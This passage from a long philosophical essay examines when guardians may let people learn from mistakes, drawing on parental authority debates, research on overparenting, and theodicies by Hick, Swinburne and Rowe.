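The lesson is worth less if the loss puts her out of business. Suppose she then has to take a warehouse job and buys only four more machines in her life instead of 40. The lesson is now worth $400, and she is $2,600 worse off. People without savings or relatives are less likely to recover from a mistake, so they are also less likely to get a chance to use what it taught them. "You'll learn from it" is therefore better advice for Leo than for Mina, even though she has more to gain from learning.

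More paternalism toward poor people would give the most freedom to make mistakes to those who already have the most control over their lives. A guardian could still conclude that the poor need it, and Dworkin mentions that people often defend gambling laws by saying that the rich can afford to lose their money and the poor can't. But Mina might reasonably ask for a cheap loan instead. With $1,500 at a fair rate, she could repair the van and stay in business, with all 40 purchases still ahead of her. The loan would make a ruinous mistake recoverable without taking any decision away from her.

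However, someone other than the person who learns from the mistake has to bear the risk of that loan. Oliver observes that young people may have to support a generation that saved too little, and that taxpayers will pay for much of a smoker's cancer treatment. *Persuasion and Coercion for Health*, an article in the Milbank Quarterly, suggested that people who live moderately may come to see the self-destructive habits of others as "a kind of financial aggression against them".

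If other people bear some of the cost of a person's mistake, they have a non-paternalistic reason to interfere, which the argument from learning can't rebut. But a small cost to others doesn't justify unlimited interference. For example, taxpayers could ask smokers to pay a higher tax and still let them decide whether to smoke.

Within a family, the loss may also harm someone too young to object. If Ana had a two-year-old, losing $40,000 on the café could mean a smaller flat and a worse nursery for the child, who would learn nothing from the loss. Ana's mother could then refuse to sign, to protect her grandchild, even if she was sure the loss would make Ana a better judge of investments.

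## Parents, children and grown children

If Ana were six and wanted to put her birthday money into a friend's lemonade stand, her mother could say no. That might be a pity, because Ana could learn from the stand's failure while losing little money, but few people would say that the refusal violated her rights. Twenty years later, her mother still knows far more about business than Ana does, so why can't she still say no?

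The argument from learning can help parents decide when to hold back, but it can't explain why they have authority over a young child or why they later lose it. If anything, it should count for more when Ana is six than when she is grown, because at six she has her whole life to use what she learns, and her parents can keep most of her mistakes small.

### Competence

The usual explanation for treating children more paternalistically than adults is that adults are competent to run their own lives and children aren't. In *On Becoming an Adult*, Franklin-Hall (2013) calls this the Standard View and finds it in John Locke, who thought that people gain freedom and reason together as they grow up. On this view, age matters only as a convenient sign of how well someone can reason.

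Philosophers disagree about why competence matters. For Mill, competent people are usually the best judges of their own good, so interfering with them tends to do more harm than good. Others think we owe respect to a choice only if it expresses the person's own will. Feinberg held that young children often don't understand what they are doing or can't help doing it. Tamar Schapiro goes further and holds that people have a will of their own only once they can step back from their desires and use settled values to decide which ones to act on. A six-year-old can't yet do this reliably, so she has no settled will for her mother to override.

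All of this works well for a six-year-old, but much less well for a 16-year-old. Franklin-Hall quotes the psychologist David Moshman, who knew of no form or level of knowledge that most adults have but few adolescents do. After about age 12, people's reasoning varies enormously, and age explains little of the variation. One study suggests that adolescents are more averse to risk than young adults. A standard of competence that excluded most 16-year-olds would therefore exclude many adults too.

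A defender of the competence view could reply that age is a rough but practical test of competence, since nobody can examine everyone individually. Franklin-Hall points out that liberals wouldn't accept such a weak correlation as a reason to restrict people by race or sex. Parents also don't need a rough test, because they know their own children.

One could accept the consequence and give people full control of their lives at 14. But Franklin-Hall thinks parents and schools should teach more than the minimum an adult needs to get by. They also try to teach self-discipline, open-mindedness and skills that will give young people a wide choice of careers. Pupils often don't see the value of a subject until they have half learned it. If parental authority ends as soon as a child is minimally competent, it ends before most of this teaching is finished. Franklin-Hall calls this the Dilemma of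 Liberal Education.

### Stage of life

Franklin-Hall's solution is that a person's stage of life matters in itself. Suppose Ana has a brother, Luis, who is 16 and more sensible about money than she is. Both want to invest their savings in the café. On the competence view, their mother has at least as much authority over Ana as over Luis. Franklin-Hall thinks their mother may refuse Luis, even though she admits he is more mature than Ana, but that the same degree of imprudence in Ana wouldn't justify refusing her.

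He distinguishes control over particular choices from what he calls life authorship, which is control over the overall direction of one's life, including work, family, values and whether to live cautiously or take risks. When Luis's mother refuses, she only postpones his control over his life. Luis knows that he will get it automatically in two years, like everyone else, so the refusal doesn't mark him as anyone's inferior. He also hasn't yet taken on a career or a family that she could disrupt. Ana has already started to build her life, and her mother's refusal would interrupt it.

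Parents may use this authority only if they can reasonably expect the child to benefit. Franklin-Hall says it gives them no reason to overrule a teenager who would gain more from deciding alone, even if only by learning from the mistakes. So if Luis wants to invest $200, his mother may still have to let him because of what he would learn. Parents must also leave the child an adequate range of options as an adult. Franklin-Hall thinks they may stop a teenager from leaving school to become a professional athlete, but probably may not force a pregnant teenager to carry the pregnancy to term.

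He also thinks that a competent teenager who won't live long should count as an adult earlier than others. The argument from learning doesn't support this, because a dying 15-year-old would have little use for a lesson. The reason to treat him as an adult sooner is that he has little time to run his own life if his parents make him wait.

An obvious objection is that Luis has no adult life to interrupt only because adults won't let him start one. A society that kept everyone at school until 35 could make the same excuse. Franklin-Hall admits that the age of majority is largely a convention, but he thinks it must leave people enough time to choose their projects and start a family. This requirement rules out 35, but it doesn't settle the case of a 16-year-old who already supports himself and a baby, and whose life looks as much underway as Ana's.

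### Treating someone as if one were their parent

Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, explains the wrong of paternalism by the relationship between the two people rather than by the child's competence or stage of life. A stranger on a bus who confiscates a six-year-old's sweets to protect her teeth oversteps, although her mother could take them and the girl is equally competent with either adult. Schroeder concludes that when paternalism is wrong, it is wrong because someone is acting like the parent of a person who is not their child.

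Schroeder also argues that adults differ too little from children for status to justify treating them differently. Schapiro describes adolescents as people "in search of themselves", which helps explain why their choices may not yet be fully their own. Schroeder replies that this is just as true of a technology executive having a midlife crisis, and nobody thinks the executive needs a guardian.

According to Schroeder, parents have a committed, forward-looking relationship of influence with their child. They know they will affect her character for years, and they have committed themselves to doing so. They therefore help determine who she becomes, and so which choices will turn out to be truly hers. When Schroeder's daughter was seven, she asked him to help her write a book. She would have forgotten about it within days, but he kept her at it with later bedtimes and some pressure. After a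 few weeks, she was pressuring him. He thinks he helped turn a passing fancy into an ambition of her own.

Schroeder calls this a kind of bet. Earl Woods introduced his son to golf before Tiger was two and made him practise on days when he would rather have stayed in bed. If Tiger grew into someone who is proud of that practice and regards it as his own, his father may have respected his autonomy after all. But many other fathers may have done the same and lost the bet, and even a father who wins may have had no right to take the risk.

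On this account, a parent's authority declines gradually as the parent's influence does, and no birthday has special importance. Grandparents and coaches also have some authority, and spouses and very close friends have it within limits. Ana's mother is still committed to her at 26, but refusing to sign is unlikely to turn Ana into someone who never really wanted a café.

On Schroeder's account, authority comes from the power to shape people, so whoever can shape them most has the most authority. A guardian who could reliably get people to approve, years later, of whatever he had made them do would win every bet on their later approval. Most people would find him more alarming than an ordinary interfering parent. Schroeder allows for other objections to such influence, for example that parents can bring up children to be content with a low place in society, but the account would have to rely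 heavily on those objections to deny this guardian authority.

### The society of Namuh

In 1977, the philosopher Francis Schrag described Namuh, a society supposedly discovered in the early 1700s by a Flemish explorer named Sicnarf Garhcs. It has two classes, the T's and the D's. The T's make decisions for the D's and sometimes inflict pain on them. They say that the D's can't choose what is best for themselves, and that the punishments show love and concern for the growth of the soul. The T's claim that they eventually "ogtel", or emancipate, each D. In two months, Garhcs saw this happen only once, to a D who looked so much like a T that Garhcs had taken him for some sort of freak.

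Schrag expected his readers to condemn Namuh, whatever the T's said about their motives. He then revealed that it is human society, with the word spelled backwards. The T's are adults, the D's are children, and "ogtel" is "let go". (Garhcs is Schrag himself.)

Schrag wanted to know what justifies parental authority, though he didn't want to abolish it. He couldn't find any difference between adults and children that was relevant, clear-cut and appeared at around 21, then the traditional age of majority. Children can walk and talk by the age of six. Puberty comes later, but the ability to reproduce has little to do with running one's life. Rationality is relevant, but it develops so gradually that one could draw the line at 11 or 31. The psychologist Jean Piaget gave a more precise account of mature reasoning, based on logical operations that adolescents learn to perform, but there was evidence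 that many adults never master them. If the test were earning a living, a child who works as a model might pass it while many sick or unemployed adults failed.

If parents may overrule their children because they understand so much more, then someone who understood much more than adults could overrule adults for the same reason. Schrag imagined farsighted people who could see that in twenty years we will regret our choices about diet or family planning, just as parents can see that a child will regret leaving school. The argument is the same whether the guardian is a person, a god or a machine.

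Whether the argument succeeds depends on how we understand competence. Suppose we could score people's judgement, and a six-year-old scored 10, Ana 50, her mother 60 and a very wise guardian 1,000. If a large enough gap in scores gives authority, the mother's 50-point lead may give her authority over the six-year-old. But then the guardian's leads of 950 points over Ana and 940 over her mother certainly give him authority over both of them.

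If authority over oneself requires only a minimum score, say 40, then Ana has passed, and it doesn't matter that the guardian scores higher. This is the better version of the competence view, but its defenders have to say why the minimum is 40. If the reason is that people who score 40 avoid most disasters, the guardian can answer that they would have far fewer under his care. Schrag rejected a minimum of experience on similar grounds. If the danger of disastrous choices justifies restricting people below the minimum, it is hard to see why it should never justify restricting people above it.

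A defender could answer, with Schapiro, that the minimum marks the point at which people have values of their own and can act on them, and that it has nothing to do with avoiding disasters. Ana has reached that point, and having a wiser guardian doesn't make her values any less her own. This is a good answer for Ana, but Luis has probably reached that point too, so the Dilemma of Liberal Education returns.

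Schrag recommended keeping a firm boundary between children and adults, perhaps at 14 or 15, while admitting that human development doesn't really contain one. He compared the boundary to a noble lie, except that everyone would believe it for their own good. He thought that people who offered to act as parents to other adults would almost certainly exploit them, because they would lack a parent's natural affection. That is a strong reason not to give a government such power, but it doesn't apply to the guardian we are assuming, who is wiser than Ana and wants only what is good for her.

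The life-stage view handles this case better. Franklin-Hall thinks other people should normally defer to Ana's decisions about her own affairs because she is their moral equal, whether or not she is likely to decide well. He allows a possible exception for catastrophes. The arrival of a wiser guardian doesn't make Ana a child again, so the guardian can't claim to be preparing her for adulthood.

The views compare as follows on who may overrule whom:

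| What gives authority | A parent and a child of six | A parent and a mature 16-year-old | A much wiser stranger and Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap in competence | Yes | Only if the gap is still large | Yes |
| The child's lack of minimum competence | Yes | No | No |
| The child's stage of life | Yes | Yes, if the child benefits | No |
| A committed relationship of influence | Yes | Less than at six | No, unless he commits himself to her and can shape her |

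One remaining weakness of the life-stage view is that a longer life could justify a longer period of paternalism. Franklin-Hall suggests that if people lived as long as Methuselah, their apprenticeship in life might last one or two hundred years. A guardian who could extend Ana's life to 900 years might then say that at 26 she has barely begun hers. She would still come of age eventually, at a time that depended on the length of her life and not on how wise her guardian was.

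The other, more serious weakness concerns the minimum competence that Franklin-Hall still requires of adults, which he sets low enough for almost everyone to reach. This makes sense among people who have to live together as equals, but a guardian who doubted that people were his equals could ask why he should accept a minimum they had chosen to suit themselves. The best reply is that equal standing among people has never depended on equal judgement. A brilliant financier has no more authority over Ana's savings than a mediocre one, and it isn't obvious why a guardian with far better judgement should have more.

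### Mill's exclusions

Rulers have justified their power over adults by comparing them to children. In *On Liberty*, Mill excluded children from his case against paternalism, and "for the same reason" he excluded what he called backward states of society, in which he thought the whole people might count as under age. He considered despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if the ruler aimed to improve them and succeeded. Mill worked for 35 years for the East India Company, through which Britain ruled much of India.

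Mill's comparison of Indians to children was a bad one. A 45-year-old merchant in Calcutta in 1859, with a business and grown sons, was no more like a child than a merchant in London was. Even if Mill had been right about Indian institutions, it wouldn't follow that the people living under them couldn't manage their own affairs. He also ignored what makes parental authority tolerable. Parents usually love their children, the children will grow up whether or not their parents want them to, and the law fixes a date on which the authority ends. A colonial governor had no such date. He could decide for himself whether his subjects were ready to govern themselves, and he stood to lose his position if they were. Kant's objection to rulers who postpone freedom indefinitely applies to him.

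Defenders of the competence view can reject Mill's conclusion about India by saying that he was mistaken about the facts. But their view requires someone to judge who is competent, and the people with the power to judge have often had an interest in the answer. The life-stage view leaves less room for this abuse, because societies don't have a childhood in the relevant sense and anyone can work out a person's age. It also explains what is wrong with keeping women under permanent guardianship. Franklin-Hall observes that women in some very conservative cultures still live under restraints like those on adolescents, which deny them control over their working and family lives.

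Elsewhere in *On Liberty*, Mill drew a better conclusion from childhood. He wrote that society has complete power over people while they are growing up, so it has itself to blame if it lets many of them become adults who are still "mere children." On this view, the authority to educate someone ends after a time, even if the education has failed. Franklin-Hall says much the same about parents. Ana's mother had 18 years to teach her about rent, and she can't claim another ten just because Ana didn't learn.

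### Letting grown children fail

Suppose Ana's mother signs, the café closes, and Ana can't pay her own rent. People may say "she has to learn" about several things that her mother could do or not do:

- **Holding back from interference:** she lets Ana make the investment.
- **Withholding rescue:** she doesn't replace the savings.
- **Abandoning:** she lets Ana lose her home, or stops seeing her.

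The argument from learning may support withholding rescue, but only if bearing the loss teaches Ana more than watching the café fail, and only if she can still recover. It doesn't support abandoning her. Someone with nowhere to live and nobody to turn to has fewer chances to choose better next time, so abandonment can make a recoverable mistake permanent.

In *The Endless Umbilical Cord*, Weinberg argues that parental obligation lasts for the child's whole life. By having children, parents expose them to life's risks, and people who expose others to risks often have to take precautions and make up for the harm. Drivers, for example, have to learn the rules of the road and buy insurance. Life's risks don't stop when a child turns 18, so Weinberg thinks the obligation doesn't either. When grown children are better off looking after themselves, they fulfil the obligation on their parents' behalf.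 But it demands more of the parents again if the children fall ill or lose their jobs.

Weinberg describes a young woman who explained on the radio programme *This American Life* why she had stayed so long with an abusive boyfriend. Without him she was alone, even at Christmas, because her mother, who knew about the abuse, spent weekends and holidays with a boyfriend of her own. Weinberg was angry with the mother. She couldn't choose her daughter's partners, but she could have invited her for Christmas, so the case shows why it matters to distinguish holding back from abandoning someone.

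Weinberg accepts that independence is usually good for adults, and that this limits what parents have to do. It may be better for a daughter to pay her own rent. But it is less clear that she gains anything by taking on a huge mortgage when her parents could help with the deposit, and independence matters very little if she needs a kidney transplant. Most people would agree that parents should take out a second mortgage to pay for an eight-year-old's cancer treatment. Weinberg thinks they should probably do the same for a 38-year-old, unless she can pay herself or is responsible for her illness.

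Parents' own interests also count, but Weinberg denies that they count for more just because the child has grown up. She argues that parents who sacrificed for twenty years can't now claim their turn, because they chose to have a child who didn't choose to exist.

Ana's café is a harder case for Weinberg, who admits that parents may owe less when adult children have created their own problems but leaves open how much less. Ana saw the figures and heard the warnings, so her mother probably doesn't have to give her another $40,000. But if Ana fell ill six months later and couldn't afford treatment, her mother should pay for it if she can. Even if Ana were to blame for having no savings, she wouldn't be to blame for her illness, and going without treatment wouldn't teach her anything about running a café.

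People who see life as a gift will find all this too demanding. They may think parents have done their part once they have raised a child who can cope. Weinberg calls this view too rosy, because nobody asks for the gift and it takes a lot of work just to avoid severe suffering. But one can agree with her about the hard cases without accepting her account of life. Many people would expect their mother to help if she easily could, simply because she is their mother.

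If Weinberg is right, parents can still have obligations to their grown children after losing authority over them. A six-year-old's mother has to look after her and may also tell her what to do. At 26, Ana may still be entitled to a bed in her mother's house, but providing it doesn't give her mother a say over her next investment. Her mother might try to regain some authority by paying Ana's rent only if Ana promises to consult her before investing again. A bank might set a similar condition. But Ana can hardly refuse if she would otherwise lose her home, and if her mother already owes her this help, she shouldn't attach conditions to it.

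### Adults with limited autonomy

Some grown children can't take full charge of their own lives. DeSante, DeGrazia and Danis (2016), in *Parents of Adults with Diminished Self-Governance*, discuss adults with moderate cognitive disabilities and adults with severe mental illnesses such as schizophrenia. Many of them live with their parents and depend on them for money, medical care and company. DeSante and colleagues argue that these parents should protect their children and also actively help them govern their own lives as far as the children are able, for as long as necessary.

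They accept that people develop autonomy partly by learning from their mistakes. A teenager who stays up too late, for example, learns how it feels the next day. But some mistakes are more dangerous for the people they discuss, such as experimenting with alcohol while taking certain medicines. So they recommend supervised practice, starting with low-stakes decisions. A man with Down syndrome might plan his own weekends before he plans his weekdays. Someone recovering from an episode of mental illness might resume making his own decisions one at a time. Parents can talk him through the options and help him work out which of his values matter most.

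A person whose illness comes and goes can also plan ahead. While he is well, a man with schizophrenia might agree that if he stops taking his medication and deteriorates, his parents will drive him to a hospital he trusts. DeSante and colleagues call this a type of paternalism that respects his long-term autonomy. It may not be paternalism by this report's definition, because he has consented.

Their approach fits the competence view well, since the adult gets more control as he shows that he can use it. Franklin-Hall would be more cautious. He rejects the idea that an adult with a "mental age" of 13 should have only the liberties of a 13-year-old. A 13-year-old can wait for his freedom, but a man of 30 is already living the only adult life he will have. Franklin-Hall would rather give him the help he needs to direct it himself. This seems right for weekday schedules. If the man misses a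 bus, he will be late, but disability advocates argue that people like him are entitled to the "dignity of risk", and he shouldn't have to pass a test before he is allowed to take that one. The case for supervised practice is much stronger for medicines, where one mistake could put him in hospital.

### Overprotected young adults

If the developmental premise is true, young adults whose parents solved their problems for them should be worse at running their own lives. Psychologists have studied this kind of parenting as "overparenting" and "helicopter parenting". Zhang and Ji (2024), in *Overparenting and offspring depression, anxiety, and internalizing symptoms*, cite a definition of overparenting as developmentally inappropriate involvement in a child's life and decisions. Examples include settling a student's quarrels for her and shielding her from bad results.

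*Parenting in Overdrive* (McCoy, Dimler and Rodrigues, 2024) combined 53 studies of young adults. Those with helicopter parents tended to have lower self-efficacy (belief that they can succeed at what they attempt), regulate themselves less well and adjust less well to their studies. The associations were small to moderate. For self-efficacy, the average effect was −0.20 across 14 studies with 6,286 participants.

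The results on distress are similar in size. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring's Mental Health*, combined 44 studies with 21,607 participants:

| Outcome | Average correlation with overparenting | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.20 | 0.17 to 0.24 |
| Anxiety | 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
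| Subjective well-being | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.20 is small, so knowing how overparented a young adult was tells you little about how depressed they are. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56 percent of the more overparented half will be more depressed than the median, compared with 44 percent of the less overparented half.

Young adults with more intrusive parents were slightly *more* satisfied with their lives. This result came from studies in non-Western countries, where the correlation was 0.15. In Western countries it was negative or not statistically significant. Hu and colleagues suggest that where families value interdependence, children may take intrusiveness as a sign of love. The figure for subjective well-being is less reliable, because it comes from only three studies and the paper's abstract gives it as 0.09.

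Overparenting was more strongly associated with anxiety among adults (0.175) than among adolescents (0.113). This fits the life-stage view, in which intrusive parents interrupt an adult's life more than an adolescent's. But the samples of children and adolescents all came from China or Italy, while most of the adult samples came from the United States, so the difference might have more to do with country than with age.

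Not every study finds that helicopter parenting does harm. Howard, Alexander and Dunn (2020) surveyed 460 first-year students in September and December and reached the conclusion in their title, *Helicopter parenting is unrelated to student success and well-being*. *Can helicopter parenting be beneficial for parent–child relationships?*, a study of families in the United States and South Korea, describes the evidence as quite mixed and suggests that the label may cover too many kinds of behaviour.

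None of these correlations shows that overparenting makes young adults anxious or incompetent. Young adults' problems could instead lead their parents to overparent. For example, a father may start phoning his son every morning because the son is depressed and has stopped going to lectures. The father would look like a helicopter parent, even though his son was depressed before the calls began.

Something else could also cause both overparenting and children's depression. According to *Helicopter parenting through the lens of reddit*, recent studies suggest that parents' own anxiety contributes to helicopter parenting. Anxious parents may also pass anxiety on to their children, through their genes or their example. If parents' anxiety had a correlation of 0.45 with both overparenting and their children's depression, then overparenting and depression would have a correlation of about 0.20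 (0.45 × 0.45), even if neither affected the other.

Most of the studies that Hu and colleagues combined relied on the children's own reports, and depressed people may remember their parents as more controlling than they were. About 83 percent of the studies measured everything at one point in time, so they can't show whether the controlling parenting or the depression came first.

Following people over time helps a little in separating cause from effect. *The longitudinal relationship between helicopter parenting and depressive symptoms among university students* surveyed Chinese students three times and found that those who reported more helicopter parenting in the first survey tended to report more depressive symptoms in the third. The later symptoms can't have caused the earlier parenting, but some students may already have been depressed when the study began, and their parents may have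 been reacting to that. Parents' anxiety could also still explain both the parenting and the symptoms.

Even if overparenting does cause harm, it may do so for reasons other than preventing mistakes. A student whose mother phones her professors may be miserable because the calls humiliate her, or because she never gets to make a decision, good or bad. Since researchers define overparenting as more involvement than is appropriate, Ana's mother can't learn from their results whether one refusal in 26 years would be too much. A better test would randomly assign some parents to coaching in letting their teenagers make small, recoverable mistakes, then compare the teenagers' judgement several years later with that of teenagers whose parents weren't coached.

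## God as a guardian who permits error

Ana's mother is only somewhat wiser than Ana. If there is a God who is perfectly wise and good and could prevent any mistake, he evidently still lets people marry badly, go bankrupt and start wars. Philosophers of religion have argued for centuries about why such a guardian would allow this.

A theodicy tries to explain why God permits evil. The philosophy blogger exapologist (2008) stresses in *Notes on Hick's "Soul-Making Theodicy"* that it should give a plausible account of why God *actually* permits evil, not just a reason he might have.

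In debates about the problem of evil, "evil" includes cruelty, earthquakes and childhood cancers as well as mistakes. But two of the best-known theodicies resemble the argument from learning, because in both God does not intervene, so that people can develop or take charge of their own lives. People who discuss paternalism usually ask the guardian to justify interfering, whereas people who discuss evil ask for a justification for not interfering.

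### Hick's world for making souls

The philosopher and theologian John Hick set out his "soul-making" theodicy in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966). Hick thought that God created people immature, through evolution, and put them in a challenging world where they could grow morally. He drew on an idea he found in the church father Irenaeus, which he preferred to the later view, held by many Christians following Augustine, that God made people morally perfect and they then fell.

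Hick thinks a loving creator wouldn't put people in a "hedonistic paradise". According to the course notes *John Hick's Theodicy*, nobody could come to harm in such a place, so actions would have no bad consequences and courage would have no point. In the actual world, people can become brave, patient and generous by dealing with trials and losses.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies*, Hick answered the objection that God could have made people brave and generous from the start by arguing that virtues people acquire through struggle are worth more than virtues God gives them ready-made. The entry notes that this answer is in tension with the usual belief that God never had to acquire his own virtues. Hick's judgement also seems less secure when applied to particular people. Many of us admire a man who became kind after years of selfishness, but few parents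 of a naturally kind girl would want her to be selfish first so that she could earn her kindness.

Hick also held that God stays at an "epistemic distance". The world is religiously ambiguous, so people can believe in God or not, and can freely choose to know and love him. If he were plainly present, they would have much less freedom to choose between right and wrong. Similarly, hardly anyone steals with a police officer standing beside them, and people deserve little credit for not stealing in that situation.

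Hick claimed only that the world gives people opportunities to improve, and that they are free not to take them. He didn't claim that suffering always improves people, and it makes some of them bitter.

### Swinburne's father and his two sons

Hick was mainly interested in character, while the philosopher Richard Swinburne puts more weight on responsibility. In the lecture *The Problem of Evil*, Swinburne (2007) argues that people are seriously responsible for each other only if they can do each other serious harm. If the worst you can do to your neighbour is not give her a camcorder, you aren't responsible for much of her life. He imagines a father who asks his elder son to look after the younger one, but says he will watch the elder son's every move and step in as soon as he does anything wrong. The elder son could fairly reply that he isn't sharing his father's work unless he can use his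 own judgement over a significant range of choices.

In *Providence and the Problem of Evil*, Swinburne (1998) applies the same reasoning to the harm people do to themselves. God lets people ruin their health by smoking. He also lets them start out not knowing what smoking does, because otherwise they couldn't choose whether to find out. Swinburne compares God to a good parent, who "steers the middle course" between leaving everything to a child and dictating what the child does. Such a parent may reward an older child for doing his homework regularly, but won't force him to do it. Similarly, God makes fire painful, which protects people from some dangers without making all their decisions for them.

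Swinburne even sees value in failures like Ana's. He argues that failing an exam one can retake, or going through a bankruptcy from which one can be discharged, gives people time to ask whether they want the desire for fame and fortune to rule their lives. "How fortunate we sometimes are when some of our moderately worthy projects fail," he writes. Ana might learn from the café's failure that she cares less about owning a business than she thought, which would be worth knowing even if she never signed another lease.

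Swinburne also thinks that a guardian who reliably rescues people makes others less willing to help. If God normally saved everyone whom nobody else had saved, people would stop taking the trouble, just as a thief feels less guilty if he thinks that "it's all insured". Swinburne regards responsibility as a trade-off, in which giving some people more of it makes harm to others more likely, and he doesn't conclude that it should be unlimited.

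In his lecture, Swinburne says that God may allow an evil if four conditions hold:

- God can't bring about some good in any other morally permissible way without allowing something equally bad,
- he does bring about that good,
- he has the right to allow the evil, and
- the expected value of allowing it is positive.

The last condition is close to the weighing premise. The first is much stricter for God than for a human guardian, because an omnipotent being is unable to do something only if it is logically impossible. A father may let a dentist hurt his son when there is no other way to save the tooth, but God could have given the boy healthy teeth.

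*A Deontological Theodicy?* argues that the list requires too much. If God could prevent an evil only by doing something he has no right to do, he could allow it and still be morally perfect, even if no greater good came of it. This is like the argument from personal sovereignty. If Ana's mother has no right to stop her, she doesn't need to show that Ana will learn something to justify not stepping in.

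### Lives that end before the lesson

Some suffering leaves its victims no chance to grow. Babies die of disease, and adults die suddenly of strokes. Other people survive, but with such terrible injuries or memories that they can't grow from the experience as Hick hoped. It would be cruel to tell them they had missed an opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics don't find it credible that God permitted the Atlantic slave trade and the Holocaust so that the victims could develop their characters.

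Hick's reply depends on life after death. In *Evil and the Infinite Future Good*, he wrote that a Christian theodicy has to take an afterlife seriously, and he left open what further "soul-making" might happen there. If people can go on developing after they die, even a fatal mistake is recoverable, because they still have time to choose differently.

But this reply makes it harder to explain why people have to suffer on earth. Suppose a girl dies of an illness at two and becomes wise and generous in the next life. If she can do so without hardship, it isn't clear why anyone else needs it. If she needs as much hardship there as other people face here, her illness seems to have gained her nothing. Hick could answer that she needs some hardship but not that particular illness, and that God can't keep rescuing individuals without turning the world into a paradise. In that case her illness is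 a harm God accepts to preserve the whole system, not a lesson for her.

An afterlife could also make up for her suffering, but making up for a harm is different from justifying it. A father who hits his daughter and later buys her toys hasn't shown that he had a good reason to hit her. Eternal happiness is a far greater gift than toys, but if two people reach heaven and only one of them was brutally assaulted on earth, one can still ask why God didn't spare that person too.

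### Lessons that other people pay for

When the elder son makes a mistake, the younger one gets hurt. Swinburne recognises this problem, and says only someone in a kind of parental relationship may let one person suffer for another's benefit. For the good of the neighbourhood, a mother may send her daughter to a local school the girl won't much enjoy, but a stranger may not. Swinburne thinks parents have this right because they have given the child so much that they may take a little back. God has given people far more, so he may take back more, provided each person still gains on balance.

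Swinburne adds that the person who suffers gains something by being useful to others. If a passenger dies in a rail crash that leads to safer signals, his family may take some comfort in knowing that he didn't die in vain. Swinburne asks us to imagine choosing, before birth, between two lives that each last a few minutes, one spent in intense pleasure that has no effect on anyone else and the other in pain like that of childbirth, where the pain benefits people not yet born. He thinks the second life is obviously better.

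Even if he is right, the person in his example chose the pain for herself, but an enslaved person had no such choice. The philosopher Laura Ekstrom objects that God would fail to respect people if he used them like this without their consent. Others, including Eleonore Stump, hold that God may allow someone's suffering only if it is good for that person, a condition philosophers call a victim-centred constraint.

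In his book, Swinburne accepts a similar limit on human guardians. If a patient can't decide for herself, her carers may not make a generous sacrifice on her behalf that leaves her worse off than she would otherwise be, because only she may do that. He argues that the limit doesn't apply to God when he decides what kinds of people to create, since those people have no other life to compare with the one he gives them. That seems right about creation, but it is much less obvious that God is exempt when he could stop an attack on someone who already exists and would otherwise have been better off.

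Critics also object to the scale of suffering, saying that no opportunity for courage or compassion could be worth the Black Death. In the lecture, Swinburne replies that if one person's injury meets his four conditions, then so do a thousand such injuries, because each gives somebody a new chance to respond well. But in the book he writes that it would be crazy for God to multiply pains in order to multiply compassion. He could reconcile the two by saying that God should permit suffering only up to some limit, but he would then need a reason to think that the Black Death fell within it.

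### What an omnipotent guardian could do instead

God could apparently have taught people the same lessons with less harm. The philosopher J. L. Mackie suggested that God could have given people free choice and ensured that they always chose rightly. Everyone would then be like Clara, who makes her own choices and never makes a mistake. *Swinburne's response to the problem of evil* connects this suggestion with a dispute about free will. Compatibilists think that a choice can be free even if earlier causes fixed it, so on their view God could have made everyone like Clara. Libertarians, including Swinburne, think that nobody can cause another person's choice and leave it free.

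A more modest suggestion is that God could have let people make bad choices but reduced the damage. Swinburne thinks this would give us a "toy-world", in which accidents might put people in bed for a year but never cripple them for life. People's choices would matter a little, but God would keep all the important ones for himself.

But there are many possible worlds between a toy world and the actual one. Swinburne says that God limits how long and how intensely people can suffer. If victims of torture fainted after a minute instead of an hour, torturers would still have a serious moral choice. So Swinburne has to defend the actual limits as well as the claim that people need to be able to do real harm.

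God might also have used illusions. If people need a contrast to appreciate what they have, a nightmare about losing their home would work as well as losing it, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Peter van Inwagen. Swinburne rejects large-scale illusions because of what he calls the Principle of Honesty. On this principle, it would be wrong for God to surround people with robots that only seemed to suffer, or to put them in a virtual reality they could never discover. Noor could avoid this objection by agreeing to her simulation in advance, but people can't agree to anything before God creates them.

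Some theologians would give up omnipotence instead. A God who couldn't prevent the harm would need no excuse for allowing it. *God's less social side*, a review of Swinburne's book in Times Higher Education, supports the process theologians' view that Christians needn't believe in a God with that much power.

### The parent who stays away

William Rowe, an atheist, argued that some evils seem pointless. His example was a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for five days before it dies. Sceptical theists reply that we shouldn't expect to see God's reasons. One of them, Stephen Wykstra, pointed out that if you look into a garage and see no dog, there probably isn't one, but there could still be fleas you can't see. *Sceptical theism, the parent analogy, and many goods* (2022) describes his related comparison of us to a one-month-old baby, who can't understand why her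 parents let her suffer.

Rowe (2006), in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, used the comparison between God and a loving parent against its defenders. When a small boy is in hospital and doesn't know why, loving parents do everything they can to be with him rather than going on holiday. They explain what they can and keep telling him that they love him. Rowe concluded that "God has been on holiday for centuries," because many people have suffered horribly without any sense that God was near.

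Believers have also complained that God seems absent. Rowe quotes St Anselm, who lamented in the eleventh century that he had never seen God. An article from IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, cites Mother Teresa, who felt abandoned for most of her life, and C. S. Lewis, who compared God's silence to a door slammed and bolted from the inside. *The parent-child analogy and the limits of skeptical theism* (2015) bases an argument against Christian theism on this combination of apparently pointless suffering and a sense of abandonment.

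Hick's idea of epistemic distance is one reply, since a God who comforted every sufferer would be hard to doubt. But some people, such as the mystic Julian of Norwich, have reported feeling God's presence while seriously ill, and believers don't usually think this took away those people's freedom.

*The “Loving Parent” analogy* (2017) replies instead that nobody could love every person to the greatest possible degree, so we shouldn't expect God to make every sufferer aware of him. This inference seems hasty. A mother of five may not love all her children equally, but she will still visit whichever of them is in hospital, and an omnipotent God could visit everyone at once.

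Rowe admitted that he couldn't refute the sceptical theists' claim that, for all we know, God would lose some greater good by comforting people. But he thought their reply had a serious drawback. If we know so little about God's reasons, we also can't rule out that some greater good requires him to deny the faithful eternal life.

### Which objections apply to other guardians

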